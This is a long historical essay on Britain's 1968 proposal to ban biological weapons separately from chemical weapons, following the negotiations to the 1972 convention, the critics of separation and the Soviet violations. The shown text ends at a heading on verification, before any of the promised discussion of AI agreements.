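# Britain's 1968 proposal to ban biological weapons first, and its use as a model for AI agreements

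## What Britain proposed in August 1968

On 6 August 1968, the British government submitted a four-page paper to a disarmament committee in Geneva, proposing a treaty against biological weapons alone. Until then, diplomats had discussed biological and chemical weapons together for years without result. The committee eventually accepted the British idea, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972. A separate Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. Britain took a narrow-first approach, which means concluding a treaty on the part of a problem where agreement is within reach and leaving the rest for later negotiation. Governments that agree about some risks of artificial intelligence and disagree about others could do the same, and they can examine more than fifty years of results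 from the British case.

### The weapons and the treaty of 1925

A biological weapon uses a living agent, such as a bacterium or virus, to cause disease in people, animals or crops. A chemical weapon uses a non-living poison, such as nerve gas. Toxins, the poisons that living organisms make, lie between the two classes.

Chemical and biological weapons had different military uses. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson told a closed hearing of the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the nerve gas sarin kills within seconds, and that one artillery shell holding six pounds of it would kill most people without masks over an area of about two football fields (*Chemical and Biological Warfare*, 1969). Biological weapons take between one and a few days to cause symptoms, so military planners generally thought of using them strategically against large areas rather than on the battlefield.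 They usually planned to have aircraft, missiles or ships release a fine mist that people would breathe in.

One treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, covered both chemical and biological weapons. It forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and similar materials, and of "bacteriological methods of warfare", which the Polish delegation had suggested adding to an American proposal about gas. It does not forbid making or keeping such weapons. More than 60 states had joined by 1969. The United States had signed but not ratified the Protocol, and its Senate had sent it back to committee in 1926 without a vote.

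Many states joined the Geneva Protocol with reservations. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) quotes their wording, which bound a reserving state only toward other parties, and released it from its promise toward any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules. In June 1968 the defence minister John Morris reminded the House of Commons that Britain and the Soviet Union had both reserved the right to retaliate (Hansard, 1968). The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, concludes that the reservations turned the Protocol into a promise not to use the weapons first. A reserving state could lawfully stockpile biological weapons for use in retaliation.

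### A committee between treaties

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, where the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies negotiated alongside eight non-aligned states, might have improved on the Geneva Protocol. In December 1966 the UN General Assembly called for strict observance of the Protocol and recalled that the committee had the task of seeking an end to the development and production of chemical and bacteriological weapons. But the committee spent 1967 mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, according to the United Nations yearbook, reported that it had been unable to give other disarmament problems equal consideration.

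The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, leaving the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee free to take up another subject when it met again on 16 July. Chemical warfare was a candidate because American forces were using tear gas and plant-killing chemicals on a large scale in Vietnam, and Egypt had resumed gas attacks in Yemen at the end of 1966. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell kept asking ministers what they planned to do. Fred Mulley, the Foreign Office minister responsible for disarmament, answered on 1 July (Hansard) that chemical and biological weapons should be a priority for the committee, with the aim of strengthening and updating the 1925 Protocol. He spoke of the two kinds of weapon together. On 11 July the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, said that the government was still examining what to propose the following week (Hansard).

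### The proposal in Whitehall

The idea of splitting the two classes was by then at least nine months old. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, traces it to an October 1967 meeting between the British Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit and its American counterpart, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Zanders relies here on *Britain and Disarmament* (2012), an archival history by John R. Walker, who worked in the British unit. The British files do not show how the idea became government policy. Robinson (2008), in *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together*, called Britain's reasons "still not entirely clear".

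On 10 June 1968, Hope-Jones, an official in the Foreign Office's Atomic Energy and Disarmament Department, sent a colleague a memorandum titled "The Next Steps in Disarmament". A 1969 letter to Meselson from the National Institute for Medical Research in London describes Hope-Jones as largely responsible for drafting the treaty text that Britain tabled that year. In July 1968, a working party under the Cabinet's Defence and Overseas Policy Committee reviewed the Foreign Office paper on microbiological warfare that became the August proposal.

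Officials had first considered building on the Geneva Protocol, but saw little hope in that while the United States was not a party to it and was using tear gas in Vietnam. They also argued over who should investigate an alleged attack. An early draft assigned this to the World Health Organization. The Minister of Health objected that such work would breach the organisation's constitution, and preferred a panel of UN experts, partly to keep the Vietnam war out of the organisation's conferences.

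It is less certain how much resistance the plan met inside the government. A letter to Meselson of 7 December 1968 from the International Institute for Peace and Conflict Research (1968) in Stockholm, better known as SIPRI, mentions in passing the Ministry of Defence's "strong opposition" to Mulley's initiative. Its writer suggested that the ministry might have opposed the plan because further talks at Geneva would press Washington to clarify its own policy on these weapons. Zanders, working from Walker's archival research, confirms that several senior officials had serious misgivings about the lack of any suggestions for verification, meaning agreed ways of checking that states keep their word, but he does not say which departments they belonged to. The officials' doubts are therefore well attested, but the only evidence for the ministry's opposition is one second-hand report. The Defence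 Secretary, Denis Healey, had told the Commons on 1 May that Britain neither developed nor produced bacteriological weapons (Hansard), so the ministry was not protecting a British arsenal of them.

American opposition is much better documented, and it shaped the proposal's form. According to Zanders, American officials were vehemently against a treaty without verification and warned the British that they would feel obliged to attack one. They could accept a paper that invited further study. The British settled for that, but told the Americans that public concern at home would oblige them to table a full draft treaty in January 1969. They tabled it that July. This bargain probably explains why the August text so often describes what a convention "might" contain.

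Mulley gave the committee the outline on 16 July. A government White Paper of July 1969, reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), summarises the speech. Mulley pointed to inadequacies in the Geneva Protocol and argued for adding to it while keeping it in force. He proposed handling chemical and biological weapons separately because the obstacles looked greater for chemical weapons. He thought a new agreement on biological weapons was possible at once, but on chemical weapons he asked only that the UN Secretary-General commission a report on their nature and effects.

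### Six faults in the Geneva Protocol

The Working Paper on Microbiological Warfare, document ENDC/231, followed three weeks later. The Senate committee printed it in full with Meselson's testimony. It runs to ten numbered paragraphs, and the first is a list of complaints about the 1925 treaty:

1. Many states had not joined. Many that had, Britain included, reserved the right to use the weapons against non-parties, violators and violators' allies.
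2. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Protocol had become customary international law, which binds states whether or not they sign, or was only a contract among its parties.
3. Even if every state joined, a risk of large-scale use would remain for as long as states could lawfully manufacture the weapons and turn them on violators.
4. States did not agree on what "gases" meant. The English text has "or other gases" where the French has a word meaning "similar", and the mismatch had fed a dispute over whether the ban extends to non-lethal gases.
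5. "Bacteriological" was too narrow a word for the range of microbes that might serve as weapons. Viruses, for instance, are not bacteria.
6. The Protocol applies to use "in war", which left its force doubtful in hostilities that do not amount to war in the technical sense.

Britain did not expect to fix all of these problems quickly. The dispute over non-lethal gases concerned only chemical weapons, so a treaty limited to biological weapons could avoid it. The other five complaints also applied to biological weapons, and most of the terms Britain proposed address at least one of them.

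Opening with the Protocol's defects hurt Britain diplomatically, because many governments regarded that treaty as the foundation of the law in this field. According to the letter from the National Institute for Medical Research, Hope-Jones had accepted by May 1969 that the criticism was a tactical mistake. In the preamble to the 1969 draft, Britain instead credited the Protocol with "mitigating the horrors of war".

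### The treaty Britain wanted

Britain asked for the early conclusion of a Convention for the Prohibition of Microbiological Methods of Warfare, which would supplement the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Each state would first undertake never to engage in microbiological warfare "in any circumstances", and so would give up the right to retaliate in kind. The ban would apply to use "for hostile purposes", a phrase that avoids any argument over what counts as a war. States would also declare that such warfare was contrary to international law and a crime against humanity, whatever lawyers thought about the Protocol's status. The definition covered any microbiological agent that causes death or disease "by infection" in people, other animals or crops. It excluded toxins, which poison without infecting, but negotiators added them later.

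Zanders observes that British thinking at this stage focused more on the laws of war than on eliminating weapons. Britain nevertheless failed to keep its proposed ban on use in the treaty. The parallel American and Soviet drafts of August 1971 covered development, production and stockpiling, and left use to the Geneva Protocol. The British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, objected that states with reservations to the Protocol would keep a legal right to retaliate with weapons they had promised not to make. His speech appears in CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*.

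A ban on production was harder to word, because laboratories grow the same organisms for medical and veterinary purposes. The working paper offers three formulas: banning production on a scale with no independent peaceful justification, production for hostile purposes, or production in quantities incompatible with the promise never to use the agents. The second would require an accuser to show what a government intended, while the first would let an accuser point to a quantity and ask what peaceful need it served. Britain chose a version of the first for its 1969 draft, which forbids agents "of types and in quantities" without peaceful justification. The American and Soviet drafts of 1971 have nearly the same wording.

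The production ban would also cover equipment specifically designed to help use microbes in hostilities. States that already had such agents or equipment would destroy them within a short period after the treaty came into force.

Britain also proposed that the treaty ban research aimed at the prohibited kinds of production. Civil medical or health authorities would have access to any research that might lead to allegations of a breach, and international investigators could examine it if required. The public should also be able to scrutinise it, as far as national security and industrial secrets allowed. These terms were intrusive for 1968. Britain kept the research ban in its 1969 draft but dropped the rules on openness.

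The paper suggests a procedure for handling complaints instead of inspections, which Britain thought could not work in this field. A body of experts set up under the United Nations might investigate an allegation once the accusing state had made a *prima facie* case, one strong enough to call for an answer. Parties would promise to co-operate fully, and any failure to do so would go to the Security Council. Mulley told the committee that the experts would take up complaints about production as well as use, and that only states could bring them. He had deliberately left open who would appoint the experts. The weakness of this procedure is that an investigation would begin only after another government had found evidence, and a secret programme might leave none to find.

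Under the proposal's unusual rule for entry into force, an international body would list the ten to twelve states most advanced in microbiological research, and the treaty would take effect once all of them, and a suitably large number of others, had ratified it. This would have made the countries best able to make biological weapons parties from the first day, but it would also have let any one of them hold up the treaty for everybody. The 1972 convention had a less demanding rule, which required 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union.

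Last, parties might promise to support action under the UN Charter against anyone who used or threatened to use microbiological weapons. Britain took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, alongside which the nuclear powers had promised to help states without nuclear weapons. Mulley argued that this time the promise belonged in the treaty itself, because there were no "microbiological weapon States" and all parties stood on the same footing. This fairly described the proposed obligations, under which nobody could keep an arsenal, but in 1968 the United States did have biological weapons, which its army began to destroy at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas in July 1971.

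On 10 July 1969 Mulley tabled the full draft convention, ENDC/255. It named the Secretary-General as investigator in place of the expert body and gave states three months to destroy their stocks. It also added an article, absent from the working paper, that would commit each party to negotiate in good faith on stronger constraints against the use of chemical weapons, which the August proposal had set aside.

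## The case for banning biological weapons first

Britain used only two paragraphs of its August 1968 working paper to argue for leaving chemical weapons until later. In its July 1969 White Paper, it added that international opinion on chemical weapons was "less clear". The argument has four premises, most of which American officials examined in secret during 1969. Their papers show how sound the British reasoning was.

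### Four premises

Governments had still not settled an old dispute over whether a ban on chemical weapons should cover non-lethal gases. Police forces used some of these gases to control riots, so Britain expected great difficulty in agreeing on a new treaty against every chemical agent. The working paper does not mention Vietnam, but the war had made the question urgent. Meselson told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that American forces there spread riot gas over large areas to drive people out of cover and expose them to fragmentation bombs. He doubted that anyone could write a workable rule separating lethal from non-lethal gas. Biological weapons also had non-lethal forms, including an American agent that caused a week or more of high fever. But no army was openly using them, so Britain could propose a ban on agents causing "death or disease" without condemning anyone's conduct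 in a current war.

Some states also believed that they needed chemical weapons, if only because an enemy might use them first. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group to the National Security Council, supports this. The United States held about 30,000 tons of mustard and nerve agents. American intelligence believed that, under Soviet plans for a general nuclear war, about a third of the warheads on ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets would be chemical. The American biological arsenal was much smaller, with eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles ready to carry the agents. The biological programme cost about $36 million a year, against $172 million for the chemical one, including tear gas and herbicides.

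Britain added that the use of biological weapons had "never been established", which was true partly because of secrecy. According to CBW Events, General Douglas MacArthur reported from Tokyo in May 1947 that Japanese scientists had described biological warfare experiments on human beings. The US government agreed the same day to keep such information in intelligence channels and not to use it as evidence of war crimes. It had also heard allegations of Japanese biological attacks in China. But Britain's argument depended less on the weapons' history than on whether armies now relied on them, and in 1969 American officials knew of no country that considered biological weapons even important to its security.

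The third premise was that people abhorred biological weapons even more than chemical ones. Britain offered no evidence for this, but revulsion did influence officials in Washington. In October 1969, National Security Council staff judged that the political damage from keeping a full biological capability "would be unacceptable".

Finally, Britain conceded that inspectors could not verify a ban on either chemical or biological weapons. A state could grow the organisms for biological weapons quickly and cheaply, even in makeshift premises. Britain thought states would refuse to give up chemical weapons without adequate verification. For biological weapons, it saw a choice between accepting new obligations without inspections and "doing nothing at all" while the risks and fears kept growing.

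This last step depends on the claim about military need. A government can accept an unverified promise when it would lose little if the other side cheated. That link is only implicit in the working paper, but Henry Kissinger spelled it out in *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, a 1971 memorandum to President Nixon. He wrote that inspections would have to be extremely intrusive to work, for Americans as well as Russians, and that biological weapons had "questionable utility", so every agency considered a complaints procedure adequate "for these particular weapons". This reasoning is sound only if all the important parties hold the same low opinion of the weapons. A government that thought them useful could sign, cheat and have a good chance of escaping detection.

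### Washington makes up its mind

The British draft convention of 10 July 1969 partly addressed the verification problem by providing for the investigation of complaints. A state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General. An accompanying Security Council resolution, also printed by CBW Events, would have asked him in advance to be ready to investigate such complaints "without delay". Complaints about secret production would go to the Council, which could ask him to investigate. Once the Council had passed the resolution, a permanent member could still have vetoed an inquiry into secret production, but not one into an attack.

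The United States was not ready to support the British proposal. On 3 July, its ambassador in Geneva, James Leonard, had read out a message from Nixon that did not mention the proposal. Leonard told the committee that the Americans were "not clear" in their own minds whether a separate biological treaty was desirable.

By then the United States was reviewing its policy at the request of Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of official records. Laird also wanted his department to stop using the abbreviation CBW, because it combined two separate programmes. He therefore had his own reasons, independent of Britain's efforts in Geneva, to favour separating chemical from biological weapons.

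The National Security Council's staff summarised the findings in October. Lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Commanders could not predict their effects or confine them to a target. If an enemy used them, the United States would need time to detect the attack and strike back with its own, and would then have to wait for the disease to develop. Biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. The staff set out four choices, from a full arsenal to research for defence only, and noted that only the last would allow the United States to support the British draft.

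Kissinger chaired a discussion of the review on 30 October. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that only the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a full capability. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, argued that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and that a strict nuclear arms agreement might leave the United States facing a Soviet biological force it could not match. Earlier in the meeting, Vincent McRae of the White House science office had said that soldiers would rarely choose weapons with an incubation period and such uncertain effects.

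On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological warfare of every kind, including retaliation, and confine its biological programme to defensive research. The United States kept its chemical weapons as a deterrent but promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. This promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) also committed the United States to the "principles and objectives" of the British draft and instructed officials to stop using the term CBW.

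### How much the British proposal mattered

The October minutes suggest that the United States would probably have given up biological weapons without any British proposal. Ronald Spiers of the State Department said that the British draft was not a high priority and that few governments supported it, mainly because it separated biological from chemical weapons. The officials focused on the weapons' value to the United States and treated a treaty as an added benefit. Richard Pedersen, also of the State Department, observed that a country that had already limited itself could argue for the treaty by pointing to what it would get from others.

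But a unilateral renunciation binds no other country, and a later president can reverse it. Britain had put a treaty on the agenda before Washington had a policy. When Senator J. William Fulbright opened the April 1969 hearing with Meselson, he cited the British working paper as one of his committee's reasons for holding it. By November, Nixon could endorse Britain's existing draft, and in 1971 Kissinger found most of the British draft's important concepts in the Soviet text. The most likely explanation is that the low value of the weapons made the American renunciation possible, and Britain's initiative helped turn it into an international agreement.

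The United States also had an interest in binding other countries. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group thought that even a state with limited modern industry could acquire crude biological weapons, and Kissinger's colleagues agreed that countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones. A nuclear power would give up little under a general ban, which would close off a cheap route to mass killing for everyone else. In April 1971, Secretary of State William Rogers recommended the treaty to Nixon because it would "bind other countries to the position we have already adopted unilaterally".

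None of this shows that Moscow shared the American view. The same 1969 report described intelligence on Soviet biological weapons as much less firm than intelligence on Soviet chemical weapons. Britain's claim about military need was right about the United States, but American officials had little means of checking whether it was also true of the Soviet Union.

### Toxins and the Soviet change of position

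Nixon's decision left it unclear whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. If officials had classed them as chemical, the United States could have kept them for retaliation. The White House ordered a review in the National Security Council's *NSSM 085*, and on 14 February 1970 it renounced toxins too. This settled the main borderline case between the two classes by extending the biological ban to cover them, and the later drafts did the same.

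The Soviet Union and its allies still wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, and had proposed one in September 1969. Many non-aligned governments agreed with them. Negotiators made no progress through 1970. In the records of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, as the enlarged Geneva committee was now called, Leonard defends treating the two separately and regrets that "other key countries" have not followed the American example.

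On 30 March 1971 the Soviet bloc gave way and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. Michael Guhin linked the move to the Geneva Protocol in a memorandum to Kissinger that day, *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*. The Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, had hinted that his government might shift once the United States ratified the Protocol, and Guhin inferred that Moscow now expected ratification fairly soon. That expectation may have helped, but ratification cannot have been a firm condition, because the Soviet Union signed the new convention in 1972 and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

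The treaty was also a good deal for Moscow. It would make Nixon's policy legally binding on his successors, without the on-site inspections that, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019), the Soviet Union would not consider before 1986. Moscow may have planned to cheat. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to Congress, reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive biological programme at the end of 1971. The approval came some nine months after Moscow changed its position in Geneva, so it does not prove that Moscow planned to cheat when it made that change. But it shows that within a year Soviet leaders thought the weapons worth a large investment, which contradicts the premise that made an unverified ban look safe.

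### What Britain lost in the final text

The Americans agreed to negotiate from the Soviet draft, which contained no article banning use. Rogers saw no need to insist on one, since states that could not possess the weapons could not use them. On 5 August 1971, the two governments tabled identical texts. Six Soviet allies co-sponsored the Soviet version, but Sims (2001), a British specialist on the convention, notes in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* that no other Western state would co-sponsor the American one. Sims thinks the bilateral talks "gutted" the British draft, apparently because Nixon and Kissinger didn't want the subject to get in the way of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks on nuclear weapons. Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon does not mention those talks. It presents the Soviet draft as a large concession that deserved a forthcoming reply, which would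 be reason enough to move quickly.

The U.S. Department of State published the final articles with a history of the negotiations. The articles go further than Britain's original proposal in some respects and less far in others.

| Subject | British working paper, 1968 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Express ban in any circumstances | No article banning use; the preamble states the aim of excluding it |
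| Research | Ban on research aimed at prohibited production | No mention of research, though "development" is banned |
| Openness of laboratories | Access for health authorities, international investigators and, where possible, the public | No provision |
| Complaints | Possible UN expert body to investigate | Complaint to the Security Council, which may start an investigation |
| Toxins | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
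| Help to others | No provision | Ban on transferring the weapons or helping anyone make them |
| National measures | No provision | Duty to prevent violations on a state's own territory |

Britain itself had given up the openness rules in 1969. The research ban was dropped in 1971, and the US government had a reason to welcome the change. The Joint Chiefs maintained that developing defences required some offensive research, and Nixon's 1969 decision expressly allowed such work. Spiers had told Kissinger that this research would be inconsistent with the British draft.

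The British draft contained procedures for investigating complaints but no routine inspections, which supports Kissinger's statement at the time that neither draft provided for on-site verification. Some writers nevertheless count on-site verification among the losses, and according to the congressional testimony on the Soviet programme, American and Soviet negotiators deleted it from the British draft. Britain did lose the Secretary-General's advance authority to investigate an attack. Under the final Article VI, every complaint goes to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an inquiry into itself or an ally.

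In Geneva on 10 August 1971, Henry Hainworth protested that the new texts omitted the British draft's ban on use. He contrasted their title with the broader British one, which prohibited biological "methods of warfare". Other delegates had argued that repeating the ban would weaken the Geneva Protocol. Hainworth called this argument "totally unconvincing". He thought omitting the ban would do more damage, because the right to retaliate would survive, states might grow suspicious of one another's innocent laboratory work, and confidence in the treaty would suffer. In a memorandum of 17 September, the US Joint Chiefs, who had fought in 1969 to keep biological weapons, also regretted the omission.

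Britain and its allies regained some ground over the next seven weeks. In the August text, states undertook "not to" develop or keep the weapons. In the final version, they undertake "never in any circumstances" to do so, so a state may not rearm even after suffering a biological attack. The final version also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The promise to help victims, which Britain had first suggested in 1968, had disappeared from the draft but, as Zanders recounts, returned just before the end of the negotiations.

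On 28 September Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands sponsored the revised text alongside the United States and the Soviet bloc, making twelve sponsors in all. Britain's ambassador said ruefully that they had compromised to the maximum possible extent. If Britain had refused, it would have been opposing a treaty it had itself proposed, over terms on which the two superpowers already agreed. Sims notes that the parties did not restore an explicit statement against use until 1996, and that they put it in the final declaration of a review conference rather than in the treaty.

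Countries had one more chance to amend the text at the UN General Assembly. Alva Myrdal of Sweden led an attempt to let the Security Council open investigations without a veto, which would apply only to the later decision on what to do about the findings. The sponsors withdrew this and every other amendment. The Assembly then commended the convention by 110 votes to none in resolution 2826. The State Department and Sims both date the resolution to 16 December 1971. CBW Events gives 16 November, but this conflicts with its own record of a delegate still debating the draft in committee on 29 November, before the full Assembly could vote.

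States began signing the convention on 10 April 1972, and Nixon sent it to the Senate that August. The Foreign Relations Committee held the convention back until it could settle whether the Geneva Protocol covered herbicides and riot-control agents such as tear gas. Britain had hoped to avoid this dispute by treating biological and chemical weapons separately. The separation let diplomats finish the convention without agreeing about tear gas, but the dispute still delayed it in the Senate for more than two years. The Senate approved both the protocol and the convention on 16 December 1974, and the convention entered into force on 26 March 1975.

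## The case for keeping the two bans together

Many of the governments that voted for the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971 had argued against a separate biological treaty until that spring. Some feared it would weaken the Geneva Protocol, and others feared it would harm the talks on chemical weapons. France, which stayed outside the Convention for twelve years, objected to the lack of inspections.

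### One taboo, one treaty

The Soviet Union argued mainly from tradition. American officials summarised its case in *Possible Comments on BW* (1970), a set of talking points for an expert speaker. The Soviet delegates said that scientists treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, as the UN Secretary-General and the World Health Organization had done in recent reports. They added that armies delivered both in similar ways and that both harmed only living tissue. They also argued that governments had dealt with the two together in the Geneva Protocol and again in a 1969 General Assembly resolution, so a treaty on one alone would undermine the Protocol.

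Poland's delegate, Winiewicz, told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that before 1964 no scientific organisation or political agency had proposed treating chemical and biological weapons separately. He probably chose the date with Vietnam in mind. In *The Control of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the geneticist Lederberg (1972) writes that American tear gas and defoliants arrived there around 1963 or 1964. He also reports the Soviet bloc's argument that if the United States refused to ban stocks of nerve gas, it must intend to use them.

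The American officials replied that the weapons differ in kind. A microbe can keep spreading and may infect the side that released it, while an army would have to move enormous quantities of chemicals to attack the same area. These are good reasons for treating the weapons differently, but the officials drafted no reply to the legal point. The negotiators dealt with it in Article VIII of the Convention, under which nothing in the treaty limits or detracts from any state's obligations under the Protocol.

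The Protocol failed badly in the 1980s, when Iraq, a party to it, used mustard and nerve gas against Iran. But Egypt, also a party, had used gas in Yemen before Britain proposed separating chemical from biological weapons, so governments were already breaking the Protocol when a single taboo supposedly still covered both.

The Stockholm institute SIPRI accepted that a treaty might have to proceed in stages, but questioned Britain's choice to separate biological from chemical weapons. In *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), SIPRI's director, Robert Neild, instead divided the weapons by whether their ingredients had civilian uses. Nerve gases and microbes prepared for war had almost no such uses, while phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, tear gas and herbicides had many. Sweden had suggested in Geneva that an unconditional ban on the single-purpose group might come first, followed by a conditional ban on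 the rest. This would also have avoided the trouble over toxins, which the UN's experts had classed as chemicals.

Sweden's way of dividing the weapons was more logical than Britain's, and it too would have left tear gas for later. But it would have put nerve gas, which the American and Soviet armies both stocked and planned around, in the first treaty. Britain could get a treaty because its first ban covered only weapons that governments were willing to give up.

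### Taking the pressure off

Julian Perry Robinson, a SIPRI researcher, objected to separating the two bans on tactical grounds. In a letter to Meselson of 7 December 1968, which also mentioned the Ministry of Defence's opposition to the British plan, he argued for drafting a single convention as long as there was even a remote chance that the United States would accept a broad ban on first use, covering non-lethal as well as lethal gases. The United States had asked for a study of verification before anyone drafted a biological treaty. Robinson thought this request might simply be a delaying tactic, or a way of getting other governments to accept the separation without noticing. He did not insist on inspections and thought quite imperfect safeguards might be enough.

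Nixon disappointed this hope in November 1969 by exempting tear gas and herbicides. In 1975, when the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of both in war, with exceptions. Robinson had opposed splitting the two bans, but he got part of what he wanted after they were split.

Non-aligned governments argued more simply that chemical weapons were the ones armies used, and that by settling for a biological ban the committee might lose its chance to deal with them. The American officials suggested only that their speaker dwell on the horrors of biological warfare, which did not answer the objection. They had a better answer to the related charge that a biological ban would condone chemical weapons. They wrote that the two had different military roles, so a state could not make up for lost biological weapons by building more chemical ones, and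 that the United States was not then producing chemical agents for its stockpile.

Neild grouped the biological treaty with recent agreements on Antarctica, outer space and the ocean floor, which had mostly forbidden things governments had little wish to do. He called such treaties "cosmetic". They were easy to negotiate because they required the military to give up little and gave the public an impression of progress. He also worried that ordinary soldiers might come to regard any weapon that stayed in the armoury as acceptable to use. Lederberg reported a more precise fear, that once governments had secured the biological ban, they would have less to lose if the chemical talks failed, which would make failure more likely.

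Neild also gave two reasons for a separate biological treaty. It might persuade states with secret arsenals to abolish them, and it would stop the development of weapons whose future nobody could foresee. Lederberg, a microbiologist, shared the second hope. He feared that molecular biology would make possible cheap weapons that could spread disease through the whole human species, and he wanted a ban before a race to build them began.

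### The French objection

France accepted a biological ban in substance, and its National Assembly passed a law against developing, making or stockpiling the weapons in March 1972, a month before the Convention opened for signature. But France would not accept a treaty without international control. On 29 November 1971 its representative told the General Assembly's First Committee, in a speech that CBW Events reproduces, that such a treaty would be "an extremely dangerous precedent" for all disarmament work. He said that states would have to watch one another by their own means, which discriminated against those without such means. He also feared that governments would keep banning weapons that nobody was likely to use and mistake this for progress.

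SIPRI recalled that the argument had also come up in the disarmament talks of the 1920s. France had argued for international supervision, saying that without it each party would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat too. Britain and the United States had thought supervision would breed ill will.

Western governments replied in 1971 that they would accept the risk of secret violations to prevent a biological arms race. Lederberg shared Kissinger's view that effective inspections would be very intrusive, and thought no country would accept them. Neild doubted that formal verification mattered much for either class of weapon. He thought it best to assume that states usually sign treaties they mean to keep, and he expected scientists' publications and contacts to offer a good chance of finding where a biological programme might be.

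The French warning proved right about the biological treaty but wrong about disarmament in general. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to inspect each other's missile bases in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate. France joined the Biological Weapons Convention in September 1984, even though the treaty still had no inspections.

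### Twenty-one years to a chemical ban

Britain had tried to address the fear that a chemical ban would be delayed by promising chemical talks in Article V of its draft. SIPRI judged the wording of the 1971 Soviet draft rather more binding. Article IX of the final Convention commits every party to continue negotiations with a view to "early agreement" on banning the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff took such a commitment seriously. According to CBW Events, their memorandum of 17 September 1971 dealt mostly with the obligations it might create.

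Negotiators sought early agreement on a chemical weapons ban but did not reach it until 1992. When American and Soviet negotiators resumed their talks in Geneva in July 1977, the American Adrian Fisher was proposing a list of "agreed key elements" in place of a draft treaty, according to a US State Department *Editorial Note*. In December 1987 the United States began making chemical weapons again after an eighteen-year pause. Negotiators settled the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, governments signed it in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997.

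The chemical talks already faced obstacles that a joint treaty would not have removed, and these are enough to explain most of the delay in banning chemical weapons. On the dates alone, the critics of separation seem to have been right. SIPRI had warned in 1971 that public concern was near its peak and that governments should use the opportunity for both classes of weapon before it passed. But in August 1970, while the question of separation was still open, the American delegate told the committee that his government did not know what adequate verification of a chemical ban would look like. SIPRI concluded that the United States was not ready to agree to one. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection until 1986. Walker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, gives part of the credit for the eventual agreement to the end of the Cold War.

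The biological treaty also helped the chemical one modestly. Walker counts the General Purpose Criterion among the negotiators' main achievements. This rule covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet discovered, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Britain had proposed almost the same test for microbes in 1969, and governments had years of experience with it by the time the chemical negotiators needed a definition. The preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention also cites the promise in Article IX of the biological treaty. Still, the biological ban probably did little to change the date of the chemical one.

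### The Soviet programme

The French warning about control came true first in the Soviet Union, one of the Convention's three depositary governments. Soviet leaders signed the Convention about four months after approving an expansion of their biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work. Biopreparat and military laboratories prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Estimates of the whole programme's peak workforce run to about 60,000 people. The programme continued for about twenty years, until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992 and ordered it to stop.

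The civilian cover defeated the kind of monitoring Neild had relied on. He had noticed this weakness himself, writing that factories were starting to grow microbes in bulk for medicine and pest control, which was making it harder to know where a weapons programme might be.

Other states had one good chance to use the complaints procedure. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States never made a formal complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

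Cheating on this scale is the Convention's worst failure, but it is a stronger argument against omitting inspections than against separating the two classes of weapon. The joint treaty the Soviet Union proposed in 1969 had no inspections either. The United States complained at the time that it did not even define a weapon, so a state might have argued that nerve gas in storage tanks was lawful. A government willing to hide a biological programme behind civilian factories could also have hidden a chemical one under the joint treaty.

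Inspections do not prevent every violation. Syria used chemical weapons against its own citizens despite the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Walker holds Russia responsible for attempts to kill opponents with novichok nerve agents. But the chemical treaty, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has an organisation that can respond to violations. It has a network of designated laboratories to test samples, and since 2018 its members have created a team to identify who carried out attacks in Syria. The team has reported that the Syrian government was responsible.

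### Attempts to add verification

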